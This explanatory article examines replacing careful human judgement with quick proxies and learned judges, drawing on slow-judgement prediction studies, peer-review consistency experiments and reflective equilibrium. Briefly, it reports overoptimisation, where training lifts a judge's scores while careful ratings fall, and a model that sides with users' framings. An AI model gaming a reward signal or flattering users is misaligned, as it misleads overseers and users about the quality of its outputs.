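# Using Learned Models in Place of Careful Human Judgement

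## What it means to replace a careful judge with a cheap one

Some judgements take hours. A jury sits through a trial before it convicts, and a researcher may read a paper for a day before finding the mistake in it. People who need many such judgements usually settle for something quicker, such as a first impression, a count of clicks or, increasingly, a machine-learning model's prediction of what a person would say. How well the quicker judgement can replace the careful one depends on the question and on what people then do with the answer.

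*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) describes a student who gets lecture recommendations from a video site. Suppose the site ranks lectures by how many viewers click on them and press "Like", which viewers do on a quick impression. A quick impression is enough to judge some lectures, such as those that are inaudible or off topic. Other lectures make a good first impression but are full of errors that come to light only when somebody tracks down the sources, which might take five hours for one lecture. The student, who may be about to build a thesis on what the lecturer says, wants the judgement of someone who has done that checking, but the site's ranking reflects only quick impressions.

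A *careful judgement* is the verdict that a stated judge reaches after a stated amount of time, evidence and discussion. The definition requires these details to be stated because records often omit them. Evans and colleagues point out, for example, that datasets of reviewers' scores for academic papers do not show whether a reviewer spent ten minutes or two hours. A *quick judgement* is one given in seconds or a few minutes, with little or no research. The two differ in time and outside information, not in style of thinking, since a person can reason analytically in thirty seconds. A *proxy* is any easily obtained measurement that people use in place of a careful judgement, and a *learned judge* is a model trained or prompted to give the verdict a person would give.

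A careful judgement can be wrong. In one of their tasks, Evans and colleagues asked volunteers whether politicians' statements were true, and scored the answers against professional fact-checkers' rulings. Those rulings served as *gold labels*, judgements that researchers treat as correct when they check or correct a proxy. But a fact-checker's ruling is also a careful judgement, though a slower and more expert one than the volunteers'.

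Some questions have no neutral expert, even in principle. A question is *value-laden* when the answer depends partly on what the judge cares about. Two students could agree on every factual error in the lecture and still disagree about whether it is worth an hour, because one wants a broad survey and the other wants archival detail. A model might predict the average viewer's considered verdict perfectly and still be wrong about either student. Anyone who claims that a proxy matches careful judgement on a value-laden question therefore has to say whose judgement they mean. A *conceptual question*, such as whether an argument about free will succeeds, poses a different problem because it has no accessible correct answer and no agreed method, although arguments can still make progress on it.

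### Why the cost matters now

At five hours each, a million careful judgements would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. A million thirty-second judgements would take about four people the same time. This is why the 2018 project, run by the research organisation Ought with Oxford researchers, mixed the two. Its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes a plan to collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and to let the model treat the quick ones as error-prone hints about the slow ones.

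In 2018 the worry was a shortage of training data. Since then AI has also multiplied the number of things that need judging. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665. That is slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gave as a reasonable expectation, despite a new limit of five papers per author. The organisers think the cause is that AI tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems. If three of the 99 programme committee members read each paper, every member would have about fifty to read, though outside reviewers do some of the reading. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, grew even faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

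The conference relies partly on proxies. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, the committee reads anything beyond the first twelve pages of a submission only at its discretion. Authors must also supply a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A talk is far easier to judge than a proof, but it is evidence of something different, namely whether the authors understand their own result. The organisers want to know that because they are choosing speakers as well as papers, but a paper with a correct and important proof could be rejected for a poor talk. Reviewers may also use large language models to check correctness and earlier work, provided the models "support, not replace" their judgement. For the 2026 edition, STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* had already offered authors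 comments from a tool built on Google's Gemini model.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used learned judges to produce a headline statistic. From its own models' ratings, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The estimate is part of a set of public metrics proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the share had been 1% in March, and none of the measured work ran fully autonomously. The same report says that about 30,000 AI agents are running on Anthropic's main internal research platform at any one time. Nobody is going to read a month of their work carefully. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that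 even outside the technical teams, reading everything one's own agents write would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and these tools are further proxies for careful reading.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a slower judgement on a related question: how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It had a high degree of access to internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot simply be used to check the 26%. Hours of expert attention made the judgement better informed but did not settle it. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained quite unsure how to put it together. The redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so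 outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

### Judges that people train and judges that people prompt

The simplest learned judge to set up is an *LLM judge*, a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text) asked to score an answer or pick the better of two. The request often includes a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A *reward model* is a learned judge whose scores developers use to train another model. Its best-known use is in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust a language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The categories overlap, because developers can also train a model on an LLM judge's scores.

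An LLM judge's verdict can depend on details of the request that should make no difference. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, showed Claude Haiku 5.5 an answer that encouraged a user to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep and did not suggest asking a doctor. The model found a violation when it checked the answer against a single rule on regulated advice, but none when it used a long rulebook containing that rule. The inconsistency grew with the length of the rulebook in every model they tested, and longer rulebooks almost always made the judge more lenient. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

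That leniency is an example of *bias*, an error that consistently goes in one direction. *Noise* is variation in verdicts on the same case, as when a reviewer is harsher before lunch. Averaging over more data reduces noise but not bias.

### Two sources of error

A learned judge that imitates people usually learns from records of what they said, and the records have errors of their own. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a statistical study of human labelling, makes this its starting point: *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a measurement, which reflects the property of interest together with the labeller's habits of thought, circumstances and social setting. The total error of a learned judge therefore splits in two:

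(model's verdict − careful judgement) = (model's verdict − recorded label) + (recorded label − careful judgement)

The recorded label cancels on the right, so the equation holds for any numbers. The two terms are the model error and the label error. Suppose a careful checker gives a lecture 3 out of 10, quick viewers gave it a recorded rating of 8, and the model predicts 7. The model error is −1 and the label error is +5, so the model's rating is 4 points too high. A developer who tests the model only against the recorded ratings will find only the 1-point model error.

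Now add more labels of the same kind. Suppose that for polished but badly sourced lectures quick viewers give 7 on average, with individual ratings scattered around that figure by a standard deviation of 2 points, while careful checkers give 4. Take the quick viewers' average as the recorded label. A model that learns this average from *n* independent ratings will typically miss it by about 2/√*n*:

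| Quick ratings in the training data | Typical model error | Label error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3 |

The extra ratings remove noise, but quick viewers still overrate such lectures by three points, so the model's predictions converge on 7.

In practice, a model too crude to tell a polished lecture from a sound one will keep some model error however many ratings it is trained on. Model error and label error can also have opposite signs and partly cancel. This happened with the first lecture, where the model's 7 is closer to the careful checker's 3 than the quick viewers' 8 is. Still, a high score against recorded labels cannot by itself show that a judge matches careful people, because that score doesn't measure label error.

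### Measuring how well two judges match

Researchers report how well a proxy matches a careful judge in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same proxy. *Mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between two sets of scores, so a single large miss raises it more than several small ones. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. A constant difference between them doesn't affect it. *Rank correlation* uses the same scale but compares only the order of the items, not the size of the gaps between them. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict.

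Suppose four lectures have careful scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a lecture passes if it scores 5 or more. Two quick raters also score the lectures. One gives every lecture two points more than its careful score. The other matches the careful scores, except that this rater mistakes the worst lecture for an excellent one.

| | Careful score | Generous rater | Rater fooled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
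| Lecture B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Lecture C | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Lecture D | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average score | 5 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Mean squared error | | 4 | 12.25 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Agreement on pass or fail | | 75% | 75% |

The two raters have the same agreement rate and overstate the average by nearly the same amount. But when they are used to choose the best lecture, the generous rater picks the right one and the other picks the worst.

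### Estimating an average and choosing an output

Anthropic's 26% is an estimate of an aggregate. Nobody acts on the verdict about any one piece of work in this use, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, but they don't always. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labelling errors can bias a later analysis even when the labels are more than 90% accurate. Suppose 100 papers out of 2,000 contain a fatal error, and a judge has a one in twenty chance of getting each paper wrong. It will flag 95 of the 100 bad papers and 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. The total of 190 is nearly double the true number, even though the judge is right 95% of the time and doesn't lean towards either verdict on any paper. Correcting the estimate takes fairly little work, though. Careful judges can check a random sample, and a statistical correction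 can then adjust the total.

STOC's committee has a harder job because it has to decide which papers to accept. Suppose a proxy scores 100 lectures and gives 95 of them the same scores careful checkers would, all between 3 and 8. The other five are slick but wrong, and the proxy gives them 9 where careful checkers would give them 2. The proxy's average is only 0.35 points too high, which is accurate enough for many purposes, but a site that uses its scores to recommend the top five lectures will recommend the five that are wrong.

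A constant bias, like the generous rater's, makes the average wrong but doesn't change which lectures are chosen, so choosing is not more demanding in every respect. It is harder in general because a high score can come from a good lecture or from a mistake in the lecture's favour, and picking the highest scores selects for both. A careful check of twenty lectures drawn at random from the 100 would probably include no more than two of the slick ones, so the judge would still look right at least nine times in ten.

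Training another model on the scores is even more demanding. A recommender can only pick from lectures that already exist, whereas training changes what the model produces and rewards any change that raises the score. The new outputs may be quite unlike those used to measure how well the judge agrees with careful people. If developers keep training, they can reach *overoptimisation*, where the judge's scores keep rising while careful people's ratings of the outputs stop improving or fall.

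## What careful judgement is and whether it settles

Label error has a definite size only if there is one careful judgement to measure it against. There may not be one for the lecture. A second checker could spend five hours on the same sources and reach a different verdict, or the first checker could admit that reading them in another order might have changed the result. A developer who wants a model to predict "what careful judges would decide" therefore has to say what that phrase refers to, and there are three main candidates.

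The most concrete way to define careful judgement is as the result of a *fixed procedure*, in which a specified judge reaches a conclusion after a specified number of hours with specified evidence. Someone only has to run the procedure and record the answer.

The target could instead be the *agreement of a panel*. Somebody then has to choose the members and decide what counts as agreement, since a majority may pass a lecture even when the panel's average score for it is low. Members can agree for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how the political philosopher John Rawls came to hope for an "overlapping consensus", in which utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers would support the same political principles on different grounds.

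The most ambitious candidate is the view of an *idealised judge*, someone with full information, unlimited time and none of the usual lapses. Ideal observer theories in ethics, which go back to David Hume and Adam Smith, use the approval of such a judge as the test of right and wrong. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines a more personal version, on which something is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. This explains how a sincere and careful verdict can still be a mistake. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness. If the right answer were defined as whatever Alfred concluded after five hours of deliberation, his concern for the puppy would count as right as long as the evidence never revealed the robot. A fully informed Alfred would know about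 the robot, but nobody can consult him.

### Reflection can end in different places

Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* is the best-known account of how an actual person might work towards a more ideal view. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. These need not take hours, and reflection begins with them, whereas a careful judgement is the result of reflection. The person looks for principles that would account for the considered judgements and, where the two conflict, revises one or the other until they fit. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, the person should weigh every plausible principle and every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could finish.

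Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, works through a small example with a computer model. A reasoner starts with three views:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker and not five.
- A bystander must not shove a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.

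The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else fits the first and last of these but forbids diverting the trolley. The model scores each combination of views and principles:

score = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Fit measures how well the principles account for the views, systematicity rewards a few principles that cover a lot, and faithfulness rewards staying close to the starting views. With these weights, the reasoner adopts the principle and gives up the view that diverting the trolley is permissible. But the conflict has other solutions, such as adopting a different principle, and a reasoner who gave faithfulness more weight might prefer one of them.

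Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two starting points for each. When two revisions scored equally well, the program chose between them at random, so even a single starting point could lead to more than one equilibrium. Still, the process increased agreement overall. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got a less encouraging result by simulating reasoners who met cases one at a time, as philosophers do with new thought experiments. When an intuition clashed with a principle, these reasoners could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or apply it more loosely. Their views tended to diverge, and could do so even when they started with the same principle and shared many intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, it is probably because their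 members influence one another. Simulations like these don't measure how often real people diverge, but they show that people can diverge without anyone making a mistake.

Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect a person's conclusions, but he set the matter aside. That is harder to do if those conclusions are supposed to define the right answer. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether the ideal version of himself has read the book. He would call it brainwashing before reading it and enlightening afterwards. He could appeal to his present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict or be mistaken. Appealing to the views he would hold after ideal reflection is circular. Adding more reflection doesn't help either, because any limit looks arbitrary,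 such as ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies.

Partial convergence between reasonable ways of reflecting is more plausible than full convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think convergence is unlikely if there are no objective moral facts, at least on the very specific values that they believe a near-best future would require. But Carlsmith points out that none of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, whatever else they disagreed about. Similarly, reflection in any order will presumably lead to the verdict that an inaudible lecture is bad, and the order will matter only for some of the harder cases.

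### Stipulating the procedure

A developer can avoid the question of whether careful judgement settles by specifying who checks, for how long (say, five hours), and which sources they use in what order. There is then a fact about what the checker concludes, which a model can predict well or badly. The procedure only has to be better than the realistic alternative, which may be a thirty-second impression. A student can sensibly trust five hours of checking over a glance without knowing where an endless inquiry would lead. In most practical settings, that is a good enough reason to specify a procedure.

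The verdict loses some of its authority as a result. If the order of the sources affects the conclusion, a model trained on these verdicts will learn the effects of an order that nobody chose for its merits. If a sixth hour would have reversed the checker's verdict, a model that predicts the five-hour verdict perfectly will reproduce the mistake. The developer could try many orders and report that, say, 60% of them favour the lecture. That is more honest, but it requires many checkers, because someone who has already read the sources can't judge them afresh in a different order. Even then, a student who would have picked a different checker has no particular reason to accept the result.

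Training a model on stipulated verdicts also holds fixed the verdicts that a reflective person can revise. Several researchers have compared training language models on competing moral aims to reflective equilibrium. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts this as an analogy but points out that training optimises a formally specified objective, whereas people seeking equilibrium revise their principles and judgements as they go.

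### Order effects in professional philosophers

How much the order matters in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, presented in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, where flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack and kills one person. The other was either Push, which involves shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, which involves using a lever to drop the victim there through a trapdoor.

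Participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after one of the other cases. Push moved much less, from 5.5 in first place to 5.2 in second. The order therefore affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases at all:

| Share rating both cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
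| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists' larger shift could be chance, as there were only 99 of them in this comparison, but they were not visibly steadier than their colleagues. Philosophers as a group did not do detectably better than the other academics. Wording also affected the philosophers' choice between two responses to a disaster, with 79% taking the gamble when the options described how many people would die and 32% taking it when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

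Half the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, with a compulsory 15-second delay. This made them less likely to rate the two cases the same, but it didn't shrink the order effect. The result doesn't show that reflection is useless, because both groups were making quick judgements. The median participant spent 98 seconds on the first boxcar case with the instructions and 49 seconds without them. The findings about expertise are more informative. Of the philosophers, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about these problems. Many of them had presumably thought about the problems for far longer than five hours, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order affected them less.

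Philosophers' views on general principles were more stable. About 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, on which harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, whichever case they had seen first. In an earlier study by the same researchers, though, changing the order of the cases lowered that figure from 62% to 46%. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the order effects on philosophers' verdicts about cases.

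On a more charitable reading of the results, someone who has just condemned the push may judge the switch more harshly to be consistent. Rawls recommended this kind of mutual adjustment, although participants would have done it in two minutes. If they were doing this, more reflection wouldn't necessarily remove the effect, because people who began with different cases could build different and equally coherent views.

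### Two committees, one paper

Academic peer review is closer to careful judgement, since reviewers read a whole paper, write a report, see the authors' reply and discuss the paper with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

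| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the reviews, and the 2021 disagreement rate counts these as agreements. Without them, the rate would be 27%. But many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The rate falls to 16% if the committees are also counted as agreeing whenever at least one of them barely accepted or barely rejected the paper.

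Borderline papers can't explain all of the disagreement between the two committees. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the committees' chairs the other side's reviews. In 48% of the responses the chair called the paper borderline, in 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair conceded that the other committee had been right.

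The correlation between the committees' average scores barely rose during discussion, from 0.575 for the first reviews to 0.586 at the end. The authors' replies may have affected this, because some authors answered only the more favourable committee. But Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of medical grant proposals in which panel discussion did not make reviews more reliable. Raters of philosophical critiques have converged after discussing them, but another group might have settled on a different verdict.

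Agreement wouldn't have shown that the committees were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to how many references they contained. As a rough check on the actual decisions, they used citations over the following seven years. Higher-scoring papers got somewhat more citations among those rejected (a correlation of 0.22), but there was no significant relationship among those accepted. The results suggest that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, though citations are a proxy too, and the correlation among accepted papers is bound to look weaker because their scores span a narrower range.

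Learned judges can also become more consistent without their judgements becoming more sound. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained on its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its rate of accepting a user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and it was almost as likely as before to side with whichever party to a dispute was telling the story.

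Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistency, because they would rather a conference's mistakes vary than always exclude the same type of paper. They found that 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 were published elsewhere. If every conference relied on the same learned model, a paper that the model underrated would have much less chance of being accepted elsewhere.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

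Disagreement between raters also limits how well any model can appear to do. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a shared part, which depends only on the item, and independent noise. If the scores are scaled to have a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at 0.30, the shared part must have a variance of 0.30, because it is all their scores have in common. The noise has the other 0.70.

Now take a perfect predictor of the shared part. Its covariance with one rater's score is 0.30, and its own standard deviation is √0.30, so the correlation is

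0.30 / (√0.30 × 1) = √0.30 ≈ 0.55

Averaging two raters halves the variance of the noise to 0.35 and leaves the shared part alone, for a total variance of 0.65. The ceiling rises to

0.30 / (√0.30 × √0.65) = √(0.30 / 0.65) ≈ 0.68

For *k* raters who correlate at *r*, the general formula is √(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

| Raters averaged | Highest correlation for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
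| 2 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

A model that correlates at 0.50 with single raters is close to the maximum here. It predicts a rater better than a second rater would, since two raters correlate at 0.30.

These figures are realistic for peer review. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half the variation in a NeurIPS reviewer's score was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores, but if half of each score were shared, averages of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies only about 0.29 between single reviewers on different committees. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their opinions look more widely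 shared than they were. When reviewers judged whether a paper might have a major impact, even the committees' averages correlated at only 0.27.

### When disagreement is not noise

The ceiling rests on the assumption that everything the raters don't share is noise. A panel might have five people like each of the two students who want different things from a lecture. If the five who want a broad survey give a lecture 9 and the five who want archival detail give it 2, the average is 5.5. Another lecture, which all ten find passable, might also average 5.5. A model trained on averages will rate the two lectures equally, although half the panel would be delighted with the first. Recruiting another thousand people in the same proportions would only make the first lecture's average more precise, even though nobody on the panel rated it near 5.5.

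The limit on a model's accuracy also depends on why raters differ. Suppose that of the 0.70 that raters don't share, 0.50 comes from stable differences in what they care about and only 0.20 from passing moods and slips. A model with no information about the individual rater still can't exceed 0.55, but one that also takes the rater's outlook into account can reach √0.80, or about 0.89. Researchers can estimate the split by asking the same people again after they have had time to forget their answers. They can also keep the separate scores and compare a model with the full range, so that no single label has to count as correct.

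Repeating the question identifies stable differences, but a stable difference may be a bias. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion, a partly heritable personality trait, predicted experts' verdicts about free will. An extravert would probably give the same answer if asked again, and averaging it with an introvert's might remove a bias or erase a defensible position. Nobody can tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to look at the experts' reasons, and perhaps ask whether they would hold the same view after learning what predicts it.

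## Predicting considered judgements from quick ones

After choosing a careful procedure, a developer still has to pay people to carry it out, so Evans and colleagues wanted to supplement a few slow judgements with many quick ones. A person's first guess and final answer will be nearly the same if a question is very easy or hopelessly hard, so a model that can recognise such questions could learn about them from guesses alone.

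The motive was partly long-term. Evans and colleagues thought a system making thousands of human-like careful judgements per second could be very capable and still make sense to people. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a talk on a pilot version of the study, Evans warned that a system optimised for signals that are easy to collect might do well at first but would eventually diverge from what people approve of on reflection.

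### Guessing against the clock

The study used two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for back-of-the-envelope estimates, volunteers judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another. One question asked whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles. Another asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45, is under 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has more than ten million people can answer that in seconds, because the angle is obviously more than two degrees. In the Politifact task, volunteers judged whether a political statement was true and could use a search engine.

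Volunteers answered with a probability, which they could revise twice as more time passed:

| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer, by | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium answer, by | 1 min 15 s | 2 minutes |
| Slow answer, by | 4 min 15 s | 8 minutes |
| Volunteers | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgements collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |

These were maximum times, and some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. The median volunteer answered only five questions in each task. Evans and colleagues used social media to recruit people who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. They had used paid workers in the pilot, but struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% to everything and looking up the Fermi answers.

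### Predicting the last answer

Evans and colleagues wrote each answer as *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*), the probability that user *u* gave for question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 for the quick answer, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. An algorithm had to produce a prediction *ĥ* of each slow answer in a test set *T*, and its score was the mean squared error:

error = (1/|*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

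The target is the volunteer's answer even when it is wrong, so an algorithm should predict a confident mistake if it expects one.

The volunteers had given a slow answer whenever they gave a quick one. To imitate a dataset that takes less time to collect, Evans and colleagues hid many of the slow answers from the algorithms during training. "Light" masking left the slow answer for 10% of the pairings of a question with a volunteer, and "heavy" masking left it for 3%. Under heavy masking, 90% of pairings had only the quick answer. If everyone had used all the time allowed, collecting such a dataset would have taken about a tenth as many hours as collecting the full one. For the pairings in the test set, the researchers also removed the volunteer's medium answer and, four times out of five, the quick one. The algorithms therefore usually had to rely on other people's answers to the question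 and the volunteer's answers to other questions.

Most of the algorithms used *collaborative filtering*, which film sites use to predict one person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The nearest-neighbour version found the most similar people and combined their answers. Another version, based on singular value decomposition (SVD), gave each person and each question a short list of numbers, then adjusted the numbers until combining them roughly reproduced the known answers. Both versions treated one volunteer at three different times as three different people. Two neural networks learned similar lists but predicted the whole sequence of answers, and one forced the answers to change by equal steps. The simplest method, a Bayesian regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time, without using the question's wording or who gave each answer.

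| Mean squared error | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, equal steps | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
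| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

On Fermi questions, the regression reduced the typical miss (the square root of the error) from 37 percentage points to 31. With heavy masking of the slow answers, it kept 60% of the reduction in squared error. This is the study's most encouraging result, because slow answers account for most of the cost. On Politifact, the regression improved predictions little even without heavy masking.

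Evans and colleagues also tested a "clairvoyant" model, which knew the true answer and predicted that every volunteer would give it with complete confidence. Its error was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, far worse than always predicting 50%. Because this model predicts the truth, its error is also the volunteers' own squared error. A volunteer who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the volunteers barely beat that after up to eight minutes with a search engine. They may still have learned something, since accuracy on Politifact in the pilot rose from 56% for the quickest answers to 65% for the slowest. Squared error tended to get worse, however, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

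A modified clairvoyant model predicted the volunteers' average answer to true statements when a statement was true, and their average answer to false statements otherwise. It scored 0.112 on Politifact, better than any algorithm without access to the truth of the statements. An algorithm that could determine whether the statements were true would therefore have had an advantage.

### Why the dataset disappointed

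The quick and slow answers were too similar. In the Politifact pilot, 12% of answers crossed the 50% line between the first deadline and the second, 11% between the second and third, and only 5% after that. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Evans and colleagues concluded that they needed a task that rewards more thinking and research, where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly.

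Differences between volunteers were also hard to distinguish from noise. When the researchers ranked people by accuracy on half their Fermi answers and then looked at the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Collaborative filtering needs stable differences between people, and five questions per person are too few to reveal them. The questions varied widely in difficulty, but each task had fewer than 2,500 of them, and the language models the researchers tried in 2018 overfitted such a small dataset. This helps explain why a method that ignored both the person and the text performed best.

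These data couldn't show whether quick judgements predict truly careful ones, because four minutes of mental arithmetic is very different from five hours of tracking down sources. The study also doesn't show that mixing quick and slow judgements is better than collecting only slow ones. Evans and colleagues hid slow answers but didn't use the hours this would have saved on more questions, and they report no algorithm trained only on slow answers collected with the same total human hours. The pilot came closer by comparing two datasets that took the same total hours, one with about ten quick answers for every slower one and the other with about two. Evans concluded that giving people time for research helped the models, but the pilot had only 500 questions per task.

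The weak results also provide little evidence against the idea. Evans and colleagues thought a better test might use questions that depend partly on people's preferences, since individuals would differ more on them. They tried asking researchers how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

### What language models have changed

The difficulty of learning from the question itself has shrunk more than the other obstacles. A pretrained language model can already give a rough figure for Moscow's population and interpret a claim about job losses in Ohio. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an earlier study, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact's claims right when the labels were reduced to true and false. That is slightly better than the 65% that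 people in the pilot managed with up to nine minutes, though the claims were different and GPT-3's training data might have included some of the rulings.

PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and these are harder to match. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims. They used an F1 score, which rises when a model finds more of the claims that deserve each label and falls when it applies the label to others. A perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning barely helped, and web search helped moderately. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts on the claims being tested, so the models could often copy the answer. The high score therefore shows that a model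 can find and apply a careful judgement that somebody has already made. Current models are much stronger, so the low scores may understate what they could do unaided.

Evans and colleagues also wanted algorithms that recognise the limits of their knowledge. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small models Fermi questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that were meant to be 99% certain to contain the answer did so only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty and 64% when it was asked for 99%. A simple correction worked, at least on questions like these. The researchers measured how far the ranges missed on questions with known answers and widened all the ranges accordingly, after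 which 99% of them contained the answer.

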